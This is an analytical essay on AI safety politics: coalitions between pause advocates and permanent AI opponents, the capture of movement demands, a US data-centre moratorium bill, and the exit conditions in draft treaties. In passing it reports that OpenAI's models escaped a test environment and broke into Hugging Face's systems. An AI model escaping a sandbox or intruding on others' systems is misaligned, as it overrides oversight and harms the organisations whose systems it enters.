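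Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI politics, fears that a badly run popular movement could ruin AI safety's two best assets, its credibility as a field of experts and the public's vague support for regulation. But expert credibility that helps with one audience can hurt with another. In a survey of 17 AI safety specialists, researcher Daniel Filan said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong. A permanent opponent of AI could make the same criticism of slowdown advocates who are friendly with AI companies. According to a former Biden administration official, Silicon Valley regards effective altruists as nearly as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

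People who work at AI companies have now made their own demand in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories had signed it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "pace" AI development. The letter followed the disclosure that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One of the signatories' main fears is that AI systems will start designing their successors faster than people can understand or control.

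The letter's signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They want the option of one later, with a third party holding every company to the same rules.

The street protesters' stated position is not far from the letter's. At Trazzi's march in San Francisco, they asked chief executives to commit to a pause if all their competitors did the same, and such a commitment would need roughly the tools in the letter. But the protesters gathered outside the offices where some of the letter's signatories work.

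There is little evidence that PauseAI would lose these insiders by allying with permanent opponents, and any who don't want a pause wouldn't support it whoever its allies were. Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* and did not sign the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included Steve Bannon and people with moral objections to the technology. But the Statement also called for a prohibition, which is reason enough for the head of an AI company to refuse. The OpenAI employee who refused to sign it objected to the proposal, not to the other signatories.

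Radical tactics could matter more to insiders than to anyone else, because insiders are the targets. In the climate experiment, the radicals threw stones at the cars of fossil fuel employees, but the researchers measured only the views of onlookers, not those of the employees. An engineer who has found the office door chained, or who has read about a list of executives' home addresses, may not be much reassured to learn that PauseAI and Stop AI are different organisations. A formal partnership between the two would remove even that distinction.

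Slowdown advocates need the help of some engineers at the laboratories, who know how to check whether a rival has secretly started a large training run. Officials listen to these engineers partly because they have so much to lose from a slowdown. Most of them could probably tolerate a coalition as long as they never had to join it. The greater danger is that officials come to see the monitoring tools requested in the letter as a first step towards a permanent ban. Signatories who wanted only the option of slowing down might then stop asking for those tools.

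## How new members change what a movement asks for

A campaign can lose its original demand without anybody arguing against it. Organisers want members, so they talk about whatever makes people join. The new members then vote, donate and talk to reporters, mostly in support of the issue that brought them in, and after a while that issue replaces the original demand.

As an invented example, suppose a group has 100 members who all want companies to stop training more powerful AI. They hand out 5,000 leaflets about extinction, which bring in 50 people, and 5,000 about electricity bills, which bring in 200. Of the 350 members, 200 now care mainly about their bills. If a company offers to pay for its own power station, a majority of the group could accept and stop campaigning, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

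Permanent opponents of AI could take over a campaign for a pause by joining it and voting to remove the condition for ending the pause. Trade unionists, parents, or people who live next to a building site could also take over the campaign, and they would replace its demand with a different one. These groups seem to have had more influence than permanent opponents in the AI campaigns of 2026.

### Reasons to stay small

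In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht predicted that neighbouring causes would capture any popular movement for AI safety. He argued that most people who want AI regulated are not mainly afraid of losing control of it. Organisers therefore have to recruit people who worry about jobs, inequality, the environment or big technology companies, and they have to keep the message simple. Those members commit to particular demands and may feel betrayed when leaders change them.

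Leicht thinks AI safety needs demands that change often, because nobody yet knows which policies will work. A movement built in 2023 around a limit of 10²⁵ training operations would now be defending a limit he considers unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because anyone could check whether road deaths were falling. No such figure shows whether the risk of extinction from AI has fallen, so leaders would struggle to justify each change of demand, and members who cared about jobs or corporate power would have simpler demands ready. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with popular AI regulation that did little for safety.

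PauseAI has already managed one such change. It had dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand by 2025 and kept growing, though its early members knew far more about AI than a mass membership would. Leicht points out that the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives, and that nobody could easily have moved them on to another issue, but that campaign won. A coalition that needs only one law might hold together long enough to pass it, and Leicht's worry applies more to the years afterwards, when somebody has to keep the law up to date.

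Leicht would rather see several narrow groups, each speaking for people with a specific interest. He points to Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation about child sexual abuse material, as a model. Such a group is hard to capture because it already asks for what its members want. It also won't ask for limits on superintelligence unless its members want them, so he would leave that request to experts.

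Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that people with other aims had already captured the movement to slow AI. He recounts how those who feared human extinction called their work "AI safety" until others used the name for smaller concerns, such as biased or offensive chatbots. They switched to "AI alignment" and lost that name too. He blames their lack of an agreed programme. Some wanted legal safety tests, while others thought such tests would make dangerous systems look safe. Some wanted to keep the West ahead of China, while others wanted a treaty with it. They agreed only that somebody should slow AI down, so anyone could use their arguments and reputation for another purpose.

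Landau-Taylor is unsympathetic to the AI safety movement and sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. In the worst case of capture in his essay, Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of machine intelligence inspired the founders of OpenAI, and safety advocates' donations and recruits helped several laboratories grow. Opponents of AI were not involved in that case, and people who never want superintelligence built are at least unlikely to leave the coalition and start a company to build it.

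He also predicted that if campaigners convinced the American government of AI's importance, it would take over the research for military use instead of stopping it. That had not happened by October 2026, when President Trump was asking AI companies to "self-police", but government policy on weapons can change quickly.

### Reasons to grow

Safety advocates are few, and Understanding AI concludes that they need allies if they want a mass movement. Opponents of data centres recruit much more easily. Fournes of PauseAI has said that data centres give protesters something physical to object to. Companies plan at least 21 data centres in Scotland. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity there that is better known for defending green belt land, grew from 400 to 4,000.

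Staying small and moderate has not reliably worked either. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Leicht could reply that California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models without a mass movement, and he thinks this slower work is going fairly well. People who think a ban is urgent will find little reassurance in those laws.

A movement can grow without changing its demand. Michaël Trazzi's San Francisco march doubled in size between March and July 2026, to about 400 people, and still asked only for a conditional pause. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that the marchers in July complained about rents, job cuts and environmental harm as well as extinction. They carried signs reading "Stop slop" and chanted obscenities about Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. But Trazzi had written the demand beforehand, and the marchers didn't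 get to vote on it. People will accept that for an afternoon's march, but a union that contributes staff and money for two years will probably expect a say in the demand.

### From one demand to thirty-three

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence made one demand in October 2025, and its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* made 33 the following March. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* gives the number as 34, but the institute's figure of 33 matches the published list. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that participants wrote the declaration's principles over several workshops before meeting in New Orleans to ratify them.

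The prohibition on superintelligence is third on the list of 33 principles. The others include an off-switch for powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content, protection for children from manipulative chatbots, broad sharing of AI's profits, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Seven of the principles are listed under keeping humans in charge, and a slowdown advocate would want nearly all of those seven anyway.

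The wording of the prohibition also changed in a way that should please slowdown advocates. The October Statement called for a ban "not lifted before" scientists agreed that superintelligence "will be done safely". In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the ban lasts "until" they agree that it "can be done safely". So the new ban ends once its conditions are met, and scientists no longer have to judge whether the companies would use a safe method. The drafters may simply have been tidying the sentence, but their coalition included Johnnie Moore, who thinks creating superintelligence would be immoral, and it adopted a more clearly temporary ban than the one he had signed five months earlier.

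Permanent opponents, if they had any influence, more likely shaped the prohibitions that include no condition for lifting them. One principle forbids designing systems that can improve themselves autonomously. Another rules out legal personhood for AI and says that nobody should build systems that would deserve it. A slowdown advocate who hopes that safe AI will one day design its own successors, or that digital minds will live alongside people, would have to give up that hope permanently. The preamble also criticizes "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, which describes some transhumanists fairly well. But the version drawn up in New Orleans prints the Future of Life Institute's name under the preamble, so it is hard to attribute the language to new members.

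Signatories to that version agree only "with the spirit" of the list and do not promise to support every principle. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American trade union federation, attached its own statement. It shares the conviction that AI must serve people and lists eight policies it wants from governments, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research. None of the eight is about superintelligence. This roughly fits the mechanism, though the institute put its demands in a supplement and did not change the main text.

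The Declaration's 33 principles have attracted people whom the October Statement's single demand did not. No head of an American frontier company signed the Statement, but Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has endorsed the Declaration. By late November 2026, more than 900 individuals and 313 organisations had signed it. However, an executive who endorses the spirit of 33 principles commits himself to little, because if challenged on one he can say he meant the others.

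The superintelligence ban more likely lost its place as the only demand because unions and family groups wanted to see their own concerns in a document before they would sign it than because the ban was unpopular. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters for the institute, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, close to the 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. The institute's other work has also widened. It planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states under the slogan "Protect What's Human". Days after publishing the Declaration, it announced that it would help Florida's state agencies train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions.

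The Declaration keeps the original demand and gives it a clearer end point, but 32 other demands now compete with it for attention. A legislator could pass a law on children's chatbots, cite the Declaration, and do nothing about superintelligence. Unions, family groups and the institute made most of that change. The institute kept the October Statement open for signatures, so people can still support only the ban.

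### The London march and what followed

PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together through King's Cross on 28 February 2026. Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the day. It ended with an assembly where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups. Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres that weekend, supported the march.

At the march, PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its app store, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's offices, the host asked the crowd whether it trusted technology companies with its jobs, its data and its children. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had filled the technology news all week, but the marchers Transformer asked about it had not been following it. The organisers had evidently reached people well outside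 AI safety, as they had hoped. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug told the reporter that nobody needed to choose between present harms and future catastrophes.

To hold the coalition together, Fournes reduced the common demand to "slow down", which leaves out the threshold, treaty, agency and exit condition in PauseAI's own proposal. Pull the Plug also demanded legally binding citizens' assemblies, an idea that didn't come from the crowd. Climate campaigners had often asked for such assemblies, and Lurken had co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. A slowdown advocate who supports assemblies is betting that the public will agree with her after hearing the evidence.

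The two groups have since moved apart, mainly over tactics. A Guardian report republished by Formosa Deportiva in October 2026 describes four members of Pull the Plug interrupting a dinner at a London hotel, where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. They shouted "Pull the plug on Palantir" as well as "Pull the plug on Nvidia". Palantir sells data and surveillance software, and a pause on training frontier models would hardly affect the company. By then the group had about 300 members, some of them activists from Just Stop Oil, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. Fournes called direct action "extremely counterproductive" and expected AI companies to use it to portray the whole movement as criminal.

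The alliance does not seem to have changed PauseAI's demand, which is still for a conditional pause. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes a PauseAI volunteer who had once hoped to cure death and still sees AI's potential. She helped to organise an emergency protest after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone within years. That week 681 people signed up to volunteer with PauseAI, compared with about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. These recruits came in response to news about the danger PauseAI had been describing since 2023.

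Some of them went to Pull the Plug instead. One of the four at the hotel, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before, had joined because of the same two events. The broader group was therefore also recruiting people who feared catastrophe, which one would not expect from Leicht's argument. The pressure may change when AI is out of the headlines. People who talked to PauseAI's volunteers outside a London underground station mostly mentioned schoolchildren losing the ability to think and sloppy office work, although younger people brought up extinction more often.

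Other campaigners diluted PauseAI's demand on the day of the march, and PauseAI returned to its original demand afterwards. It could do so because it had kept its own name, members and leaders. People who oppose AI permanently seem to have played little part in either change.

### A bill about data centres

The data-centre bill is the closest any of these campaigns has come to a law. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes the 2023 pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence in its opening findings, but the rest of the bill contains much less about safety.

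The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including ones already under construction, until Congress had passed laws that met these conditions:

| Condition for resuming construction | Main concern |
|---|---|
| The federal government approves AI products before release | Safety, privacy, civil rights and "the future of humanity" |
| Policies prevent AI from displacing workers | Jobs |
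| The public shares the wealth of AI companies | Inequality |
| New data centres do not raise electricity bills | Household costs |
| They do not harm the climate or environment | Environment |
| Affected communities can reject them | Local control |
| They receive no government subsidy | Public money |
| They create union jobs | Labour |

Only the first of the eight conditions deals with dangerous AI, and it covers products that companies release. A company could train a superintelligence in an existing data centre and use it privately without approval. The bill would also make the Secretary of Energy report to Congress every quarter on each data centre's water, noise, wages, cooling chemicals and other matters. The list omits which models a company trains there and how much computing power it uses to train them, which a safety advocate would surely have put first.

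The bill would still slow AI down. Frontier models need enormous data centres, so a halt on building them would limit how much computing power American companies could add. Companies could still use the computing power they already have and find more efficient training methods. The bill would also cover projects that nobody in AI safety worries about, because it applies to any site above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or enough electricity for densely packed servers.

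The bill would forbid exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, to keep development from moving abroad. "Comparable" refers to all the conditions in the table, so under a literal reading, a country that had banned superintelligence and inspected every training run might still get no chips because it subsidised data centres or had no rule about union jobs.

Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue*, written just after the bill appeared, that this was bound to happen. Campaigners on jobs, wealth and the environment have bigger constituencies than people who fear extinction, so legislators will favour them whenever the two groups disagree on details. Legislators will also want a victory before the presidential primaries, and they will leave the hardest part, an international treaty, for later. He thinks the result would be worse than no pause. If the United States alone stopped,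 chips, money and researchers would gather elsewhere, possibly outside any democracy's control. Export controls would not prevent this for long, because other countries already have some hardware and supply chains can move.

Leicht adds that the same mix of people succeeded when they only had to stop something. In 2025 they helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws without having to agree on what the states should do, whereas writing a law requires them to agree on what it should say. His argument is weakest where it assumes that a flawed American pause would pass and stay flawed, since he also thinks it is unlikely to pass. Readers who expect the current race to end in catastrophe may also prefer a few years' delay to none, even if another country takes the lead.

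### How far the bill has got

Congress did not take up the AI data center moratorium bill in 2026. When Sanders introduced it in March, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, both moderate Democrats, attacked the idea within hours. Leicht, who quotes the word "idiocy" from their attacks, concluded that no moderates were waiting to offer a gentler version. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors.

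Moderates did offer a bill, but it was about electricity. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would ask state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked it, and their leader called it a fraud.

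The November elections improved the chances of a moratorium on data centres. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won the House and will hold 56 seats in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for a data-centre moratorium that month. But even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and the Democrats are not united on this. President Trump, who wants the data centres built, could also veto a moratorium.

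The supporters' reasons have moved further from safety since March. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that Representative Chellie Pingree talked about energy prices, the grid, air and water at a press conference that the environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted outside the Capitol on 17 November. Other Democrats have started with smaller bills, such as a ban on data centres on public land. Saxena's *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (2026) describes a package on electricity costs, water, farmland and secret agreements with officials. If Congress passed only Landsman's package, many opponents of data centres would have most of what they wanted, and AI development would continue.

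In this case, new demands largely replaced the original one. A pause until AI is safe became a pause on construction until Congress had resolved a long list of complaints, and some of the bill's allies may accept less than the full list. Environmental groups, unions and people worried about their household bills brought about the change, or politicians made it to please them. There is little sign that people who want AI never built had much influence, although one clause would suit them well. The moratorium ends only if a later law expressly terminates it, so 41 senators could block that law with a filibuster, however safe AI had become.

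The influence has also run the other way. *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion article published by Common Dreams in October 2026, includes a call from a partner organisation of Food & Water Watch for a ban on superintelligence as well as the moratorium. *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*, from UA.News, reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona listed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence among the first things Democrats should do after the election. Sanders put the superintelligence ban into separate legislation in September, where it can't be traded away in a dispute over electricity bills. More than 500 organisations have joined Food & Water Watch's call for a moratorium, but they signed up to stop data centres, and it isn't clear how many would also campaign against superintelligence.

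## Terms on which the two camps can work together

Slowdown advocates and permanent opponents of AI can cooperate loosely or closely. Two groups might lobby the same senator without speaking to each other, or they might merge. Closer cooperation usually makes a campaign stronger, but it also gives each partner more say over what the campaign demands and makes it harder to leave.

| Form of cooperation | What it commits partners to | What a slowdown advocate gains | Risk that remains |
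|---|---|---|---|
| Separate campaigns, no contact | Nothing | Extra pressure on politicians, and freedom to criticise the other group | The public confuses the groups |
| Joint statement | One text | A longer and more varied list of names | Signatories read the text differently |
| Shared event | One demand and some rules, for a day | A bigger crowd and more news coverage | A partner's speech or arrest becomes the story |
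| Standing coalition | Shared rules, staff and money, for years | Steady lobbying, and a way to discipline partners | Partners expect a vote on the demand |
| Merged organisation | Everything | One budget and one leadership | New members vote to drop the exit condition |

Groups that stay entirely separate can still end up sharing a reputation. After the attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) introduced PauseAI and Stop AI together as "two anti-AI groups with similar names".

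The two camps can also share an event without giving up much. Stop AI joined a "Stop the AI Race" protest in San Francisco that spring, according to Fortune. The demand at Michaël Trazzi's marches was still a conditional pause in July, so Stop AI's presence does not seem to have changed it.

Partners in a standing coalition can discipline each other in ways that groups that only march together can't. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition against autonomous weapons, reserves the right in its *Code of Conduct* (2021) to deny funding to participants who misbehave, ban them from events and inform their organisations.

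A full merger of the two camps looks unpromising. Even PauseAI and its American branch, which both want a conditional pause, have split. PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of the branch in 2026, according to the LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

### One demand and nothing else

MIRI argues for a single-issue coalition against superintelligence in *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people had urged MIRI to oppose AI art and robotic weapons too, arguing that "anti-AI" is a simpler message than "anti-superintelligence", but MIRI refused. It wants to include people who disagree about AI art, drones, self-driving cars and AI in schools, and it thinks the coalition would fall apart if everyone first had to accept a long list of other demands.

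The page compares this with the Cold War. East and West saw each other as a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear annihilation as a separate danger, so they could set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and negotiate treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

MIRI's advice fits what happened to the data-centre bill, where electricity costs and union jobs crowded out safety. It is less helpful about permanent opponents. A member can put aside her opinion of AI art because a ban on superintelligence doesn't affect it, but she can't put aside her view of how long the ban should last, because that is one of the ban's terms. *Keep the Coalition Large* does not discuss the ban's duration. A coalition that followed MIRI's advice and kept every other issue out could still split when somebody proposed lifting the ban.

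### Agreement without shared reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) makes a more theoretical case for this sort of alliance, though it addresses a different division, between researchers who worry about AI's near-term effects and those who worry about its long-term ones. It proposes that the two groups work together through an incompletely theorized agreement, an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on an action without agreeing on the reasons for it.

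The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how judges with incompatible theories of law can agree on who should win a case. The philosopher Jacques Maritain similarly described how people with violently opposed beliefs had agreed on a list of human rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. Likewise, a pastor who thinks it immoral to create a superior mind and an engineer who fears extinction can both support a ban on superintelligence without either having to convert the other first.

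Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements are brittle. They can break down suddenly, and their principles may be too vague to guide anyone, so they work best as a stopgap. Cooperation was also easier for the groups Stix and Maas had in mind, because a government can correct biased hiring software this year and prepare for more dangerous systems at the same time. Both groups could get what they wanted without ever settling their disagreement. Slowdown advocates and permanent opponents can work together well until someone shows that superintelligence is safe, but then they will want opposite decisions.

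At that point the partners' reasons matter again, because each reason implies a different answer to whether the evidence is good enough. If the partners haven't agreed how to decide, the side that likes the existing rule wins by doing nothing, as opponents of whaling did. The partners don't need to agree on the answer when they form the alliance, but they would be wise to agree on who will decide and by what majority.

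### Deep-sea mining and the death penalty

Opponents of deep-sea mining campaign together even though they publicly disagree about how long it should be stopped. Companies want to collect metal-rich nodules from the ocean floor, and outside national waters they are supposed to get permission from the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body. France has called for a ban, Chile proposed a fifteen-year moratorium, and Germany supports a "precautionary pause". The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, a network of campaign groups, includes governments with any of these positions in a single count, which reached 37 in June 2025.

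The campaign has probably helped delay mining. The Authority's members missed their July 2023 and July 2025 targets for finishing the mining rules. By July 2025 no company had started commercial mining on the international seabed, though the Authority had not adopted a moratorium of any length. Governments were also arguing about royalties and environmental standards, which would have slowed the rules anyway. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law, which he could do because the United States never joined the Authority.

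This way of counting suits a campaign that gains from deadlock. Mining companies were waiting for governments to agree on rules, so every month of argument delayed mining, which supporters of a ban, a moratorium and a pause all wanted. AI companies aren't waiting for rules, so campaigners against superintelligence need governments to pass a law, and a legislature would have to choose one of the three.

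Campaigners against the death penalty named their final goal. In December 2007 the United Nations General Assembly called on governments to stop executions "with a view to abolishing the death penalty". The resolution passed by 104 votes to 54, with 29 abstentions. The Assembly has voted on similar resolutions regularly since then, and the one in December 2024 passed by 130 to 32, with 22 abstentions. Some governments that vote for these resolutions have not abolished the death penalty themselves. Algeria, for example, keeps it in law but has executed nobody since 1993.

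The resolutions are not binding. Countries have continued to abolish the death penalty since 2007, but they were already doing so steadily before then. Amnesty International recorded more than 1,500 executions in 2024, the most since 2015, and it can't count those in China. So the wording attracted votes, but there is little sign that it restrained the governments that carry out most executions.

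Naming the goal at least makes deception difficult. Oklahoma stopped executions in 2015 after using the wrong drug, revised its procedure, and started again in 2021. A government that wanted that kind of pause would know from the UN text that its allies wanted something else. An AI treaty could be just as explicit by calling for a pause "with a view to" building superintelligence safely, or with a view to never building it. Either wording would put off one camp, which is presumably why the Statement on Superintelligence contains neither.

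### Aims, money and conduct

A group can also publish its own goal without putting it in the joint demand. PauseAI lists among its values that AI should benefit humanity "or not at all", which many permanent opponents could accept. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors are more explicit about wanting superintelligence later. In July 2026 they published a plan to spread its development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", as Larsen put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). A permanent opponent who joins a march with Kokotajlo can quickly learn from the plan when their goals will conflict.

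This candour may drive away supporters. Commenters on *New report*, a LessWrong post about MIRI's draft agreement, compared a complete shutdown with a plan for slower, supervised development. One who preferred the supervised plan thought a shutdown would appeal more to people who dislike technology in general, because the supervised plan would have AI automate much of the economy first. A defender of MIRI's draft answered that MIRI clearly intends somebody to build superintelligence eventually, but conceded that the treaty's text doesn't emphasise this. A partner who relies on published goals should therefore check that they appear in the document people are signing.

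PauseAI also discloses its total funding, which *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* gives as $600,000 since 2023, for a network with an organised presence in more than 15 countries. Allies would want the donors' names as well, since the dispute over Humans First was about who had paid. Disclosure may drive away an occasional partner who won't work with anyone funded by a technology billionaire, but that partner would probably leave anyway, and more angrily, after reading about the funding in The Dossier.

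Conduct rules sort people by tactics. PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* requires marchers to pledge to remain nonviolent and avoid offensive language. After someone associated with Stop AI allegedly threatened violence against OpenAI employees, PauseAI's American branch said its volunteers must also sign an agreement to obey the law, according to the forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Joe Allen, who campaigns lawfully, could sign that agreement, but Stop AI's door-blockers would have to give up their main tactic to do so. The rule about language would be harder to enforce in a large coalition, given what Trazzi's marchers were chanting in July.

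Such rules govern what people do inside a group. The man later accused of attacking Altman's house had joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to Stop AI's account in Fortune, the group answered with a firm yes and he stopped posting. The alleged attack came several months later.

### Who decides that superintelligence is safe

Existing treaties offer little guidance on how to write an exit condition. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the ending clauses of eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None of the clauses includes criteria for ending the whole treaty because it has succeeded. They mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

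Drafters of AI agreements have had to invent something, and three of their designs differ a good deal.

| | Miotti (2023) | Scher and colleagues (2025) | Finke (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A new international agency | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China | The member governments, on conditions that a new organisation proposes |
| Test | "Compelling evidence" that superintelligence can be built safely | Still open, with several suggestions | Experts write it during the ban |
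| Regular review | Every year | Every three years | After five years |
| If nobody can agree | Limits continue | Limits continue | Limits end, unless members extend them by two years |

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, wrote the earliest of them. ControlAI's current campaign gives no end date, but *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a moratorium that could end. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the agency could lift it after finding good evidence that the agency could build superintelligence safely. The same agency would do the research, so it would be judging its own work. A separate paragraph of the draft forbids human-level AI and superintelligence outright, and the agency's power to lift the moratorium covers only the limit on computing power. A permanent opponent could therefore argue that the outright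 ban remained in force after the limit was lifted.

MIRI's researchers are vaguer about the test. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would let the Executive Council decide on changes. Their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a research field with a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, and strong controls on misuse. They add that world leaders may also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. That addition is risky for slowdown advocates, because each extra problem gives permanent opponents another reason to say that the time has not come, and nobody expects to solve unemployment completely.

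Commenters on *New report* disagreed about whether this counts as an exit plan. One who defended MIRI thought it did, because the governing body could decide once researchers brought it credible evidence of safety, and anything more specific would be guesswork. The commenter who preferred supervised development objected that the draft also restricts the research that would produce the evidence. This is the more serious complaint, because the authority to end a ban is no use if the ban stops anyone from making the case for ending it.

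Precise tests have their own problems. Finke considers requiring that a capable AI system produce no harmful output when well-paid testers attack it. In one trial of this kind, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system and none beat it on all ten tasks. When the developers then opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A safety test also has to be hard to sabotage. Finke points out that if the condition for lifting a ban were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an accident.

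Permanent opponents will react differently to a named judge, depending on why they oppose superintelligence. Someone who shares Roman Yampolskiy's belief that control is impossible could accept a strict and independent judge, because she expects the judge to keep refusing approval. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be wrong even if it were safe has no reason to let anyone approve it.

### What happens if nobody agrees

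The default matters even more than the judge, and the published designs set opposite defaults. MIRI's draft has unlimited duration, and amending its main articles takes a consensus of the Executive Council, so any one member can keep the restrictions in place. As an invented example, if each member independently had an 80% chance of agreeing to lift them, a council of two would agree 64% of the time, a council of five 33%, and a council of ten 11%. Scher and colleagues expect to add members as other countries become important to AI. Each addition would give permanent opponents another government to try to persuade, and persuading any one would be enough to keep the restrictions.

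Leaving the treaty would not help an impatient country either. It would have to give twelve months' notice, then hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and the remaining members could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force if it tried to build superintelligence. These rules are excellent for restraining a country that wants to race ahead recklessly, but a country that has found a safe method and can't get the council to listen could proceed only by defying the other members. Treaties of unlimited duration do sometimes collapse. MIRI's *Article XV* gives the example of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which the United States left in 2019.

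Finke recommends an agreement that would expire unless governments agreed to continue it. An organisation would spend the first five years proposing conditions for raising the limit on computing power in steps. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO, 33 governments in all, have signed. If all 33 had to agree, one that wanted to race ahead on AI could block both the conditions and the extension, and the limits would lapse with nobody any safer. If unanimity looks unlikely, Finke suggests letting a smaller group of signatories decide, which would reduce this danger.

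People who oppose AI permanently have reason to dislike expiry dates, since they would have to win the argument again at each renewal. But a restriction can outlast its original expiry date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Opponents of AI who expect the public to stay on their side could risk an expiry date too, as Charles Krauthammer did when he backed a four-year moratorium on cloning research.

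A compromise would put some of the burden on each camp. The ban could continue until an independent panel found that the condition for lifting it had been met, and then end unless a majority of governments voted to keep it. California's nuclear law works roughly this way. A reckless government couldn't end such a ban by refusing to cooperate, and permanent opponents couldn't keep it with the votes of only a small minority of governments.

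Permanent opponents of AI might well refuse these terms, but a slowdown advocate can lose some of them and still do better with the alliance than without it. In the earlier invented example, with the value of no ban at 30, campaigning alone was worth 35.8 and the alliance 35.6. Suppose the compromise drives away enough allies to cut the alliance's chance of winning a ban from 20% to 15%, but also cuts the share of permanent bans from 70% to 30%. The alliance is then worth 0.85 × 30 + 0.15 × 82 = 37.8, more than either earlier figure. It remains the better option as long as its chance of winning is at least 12%.

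The refusals would also be informative, up to a point. An ally who says she wants a ban "until it is safe" but rejects every panel, test and majority that could end it probably means "never". But an ally who rejects a particular panel because AI companies would choose its members may be right about that panel, and offering her a different one would test whether that is her real objection.
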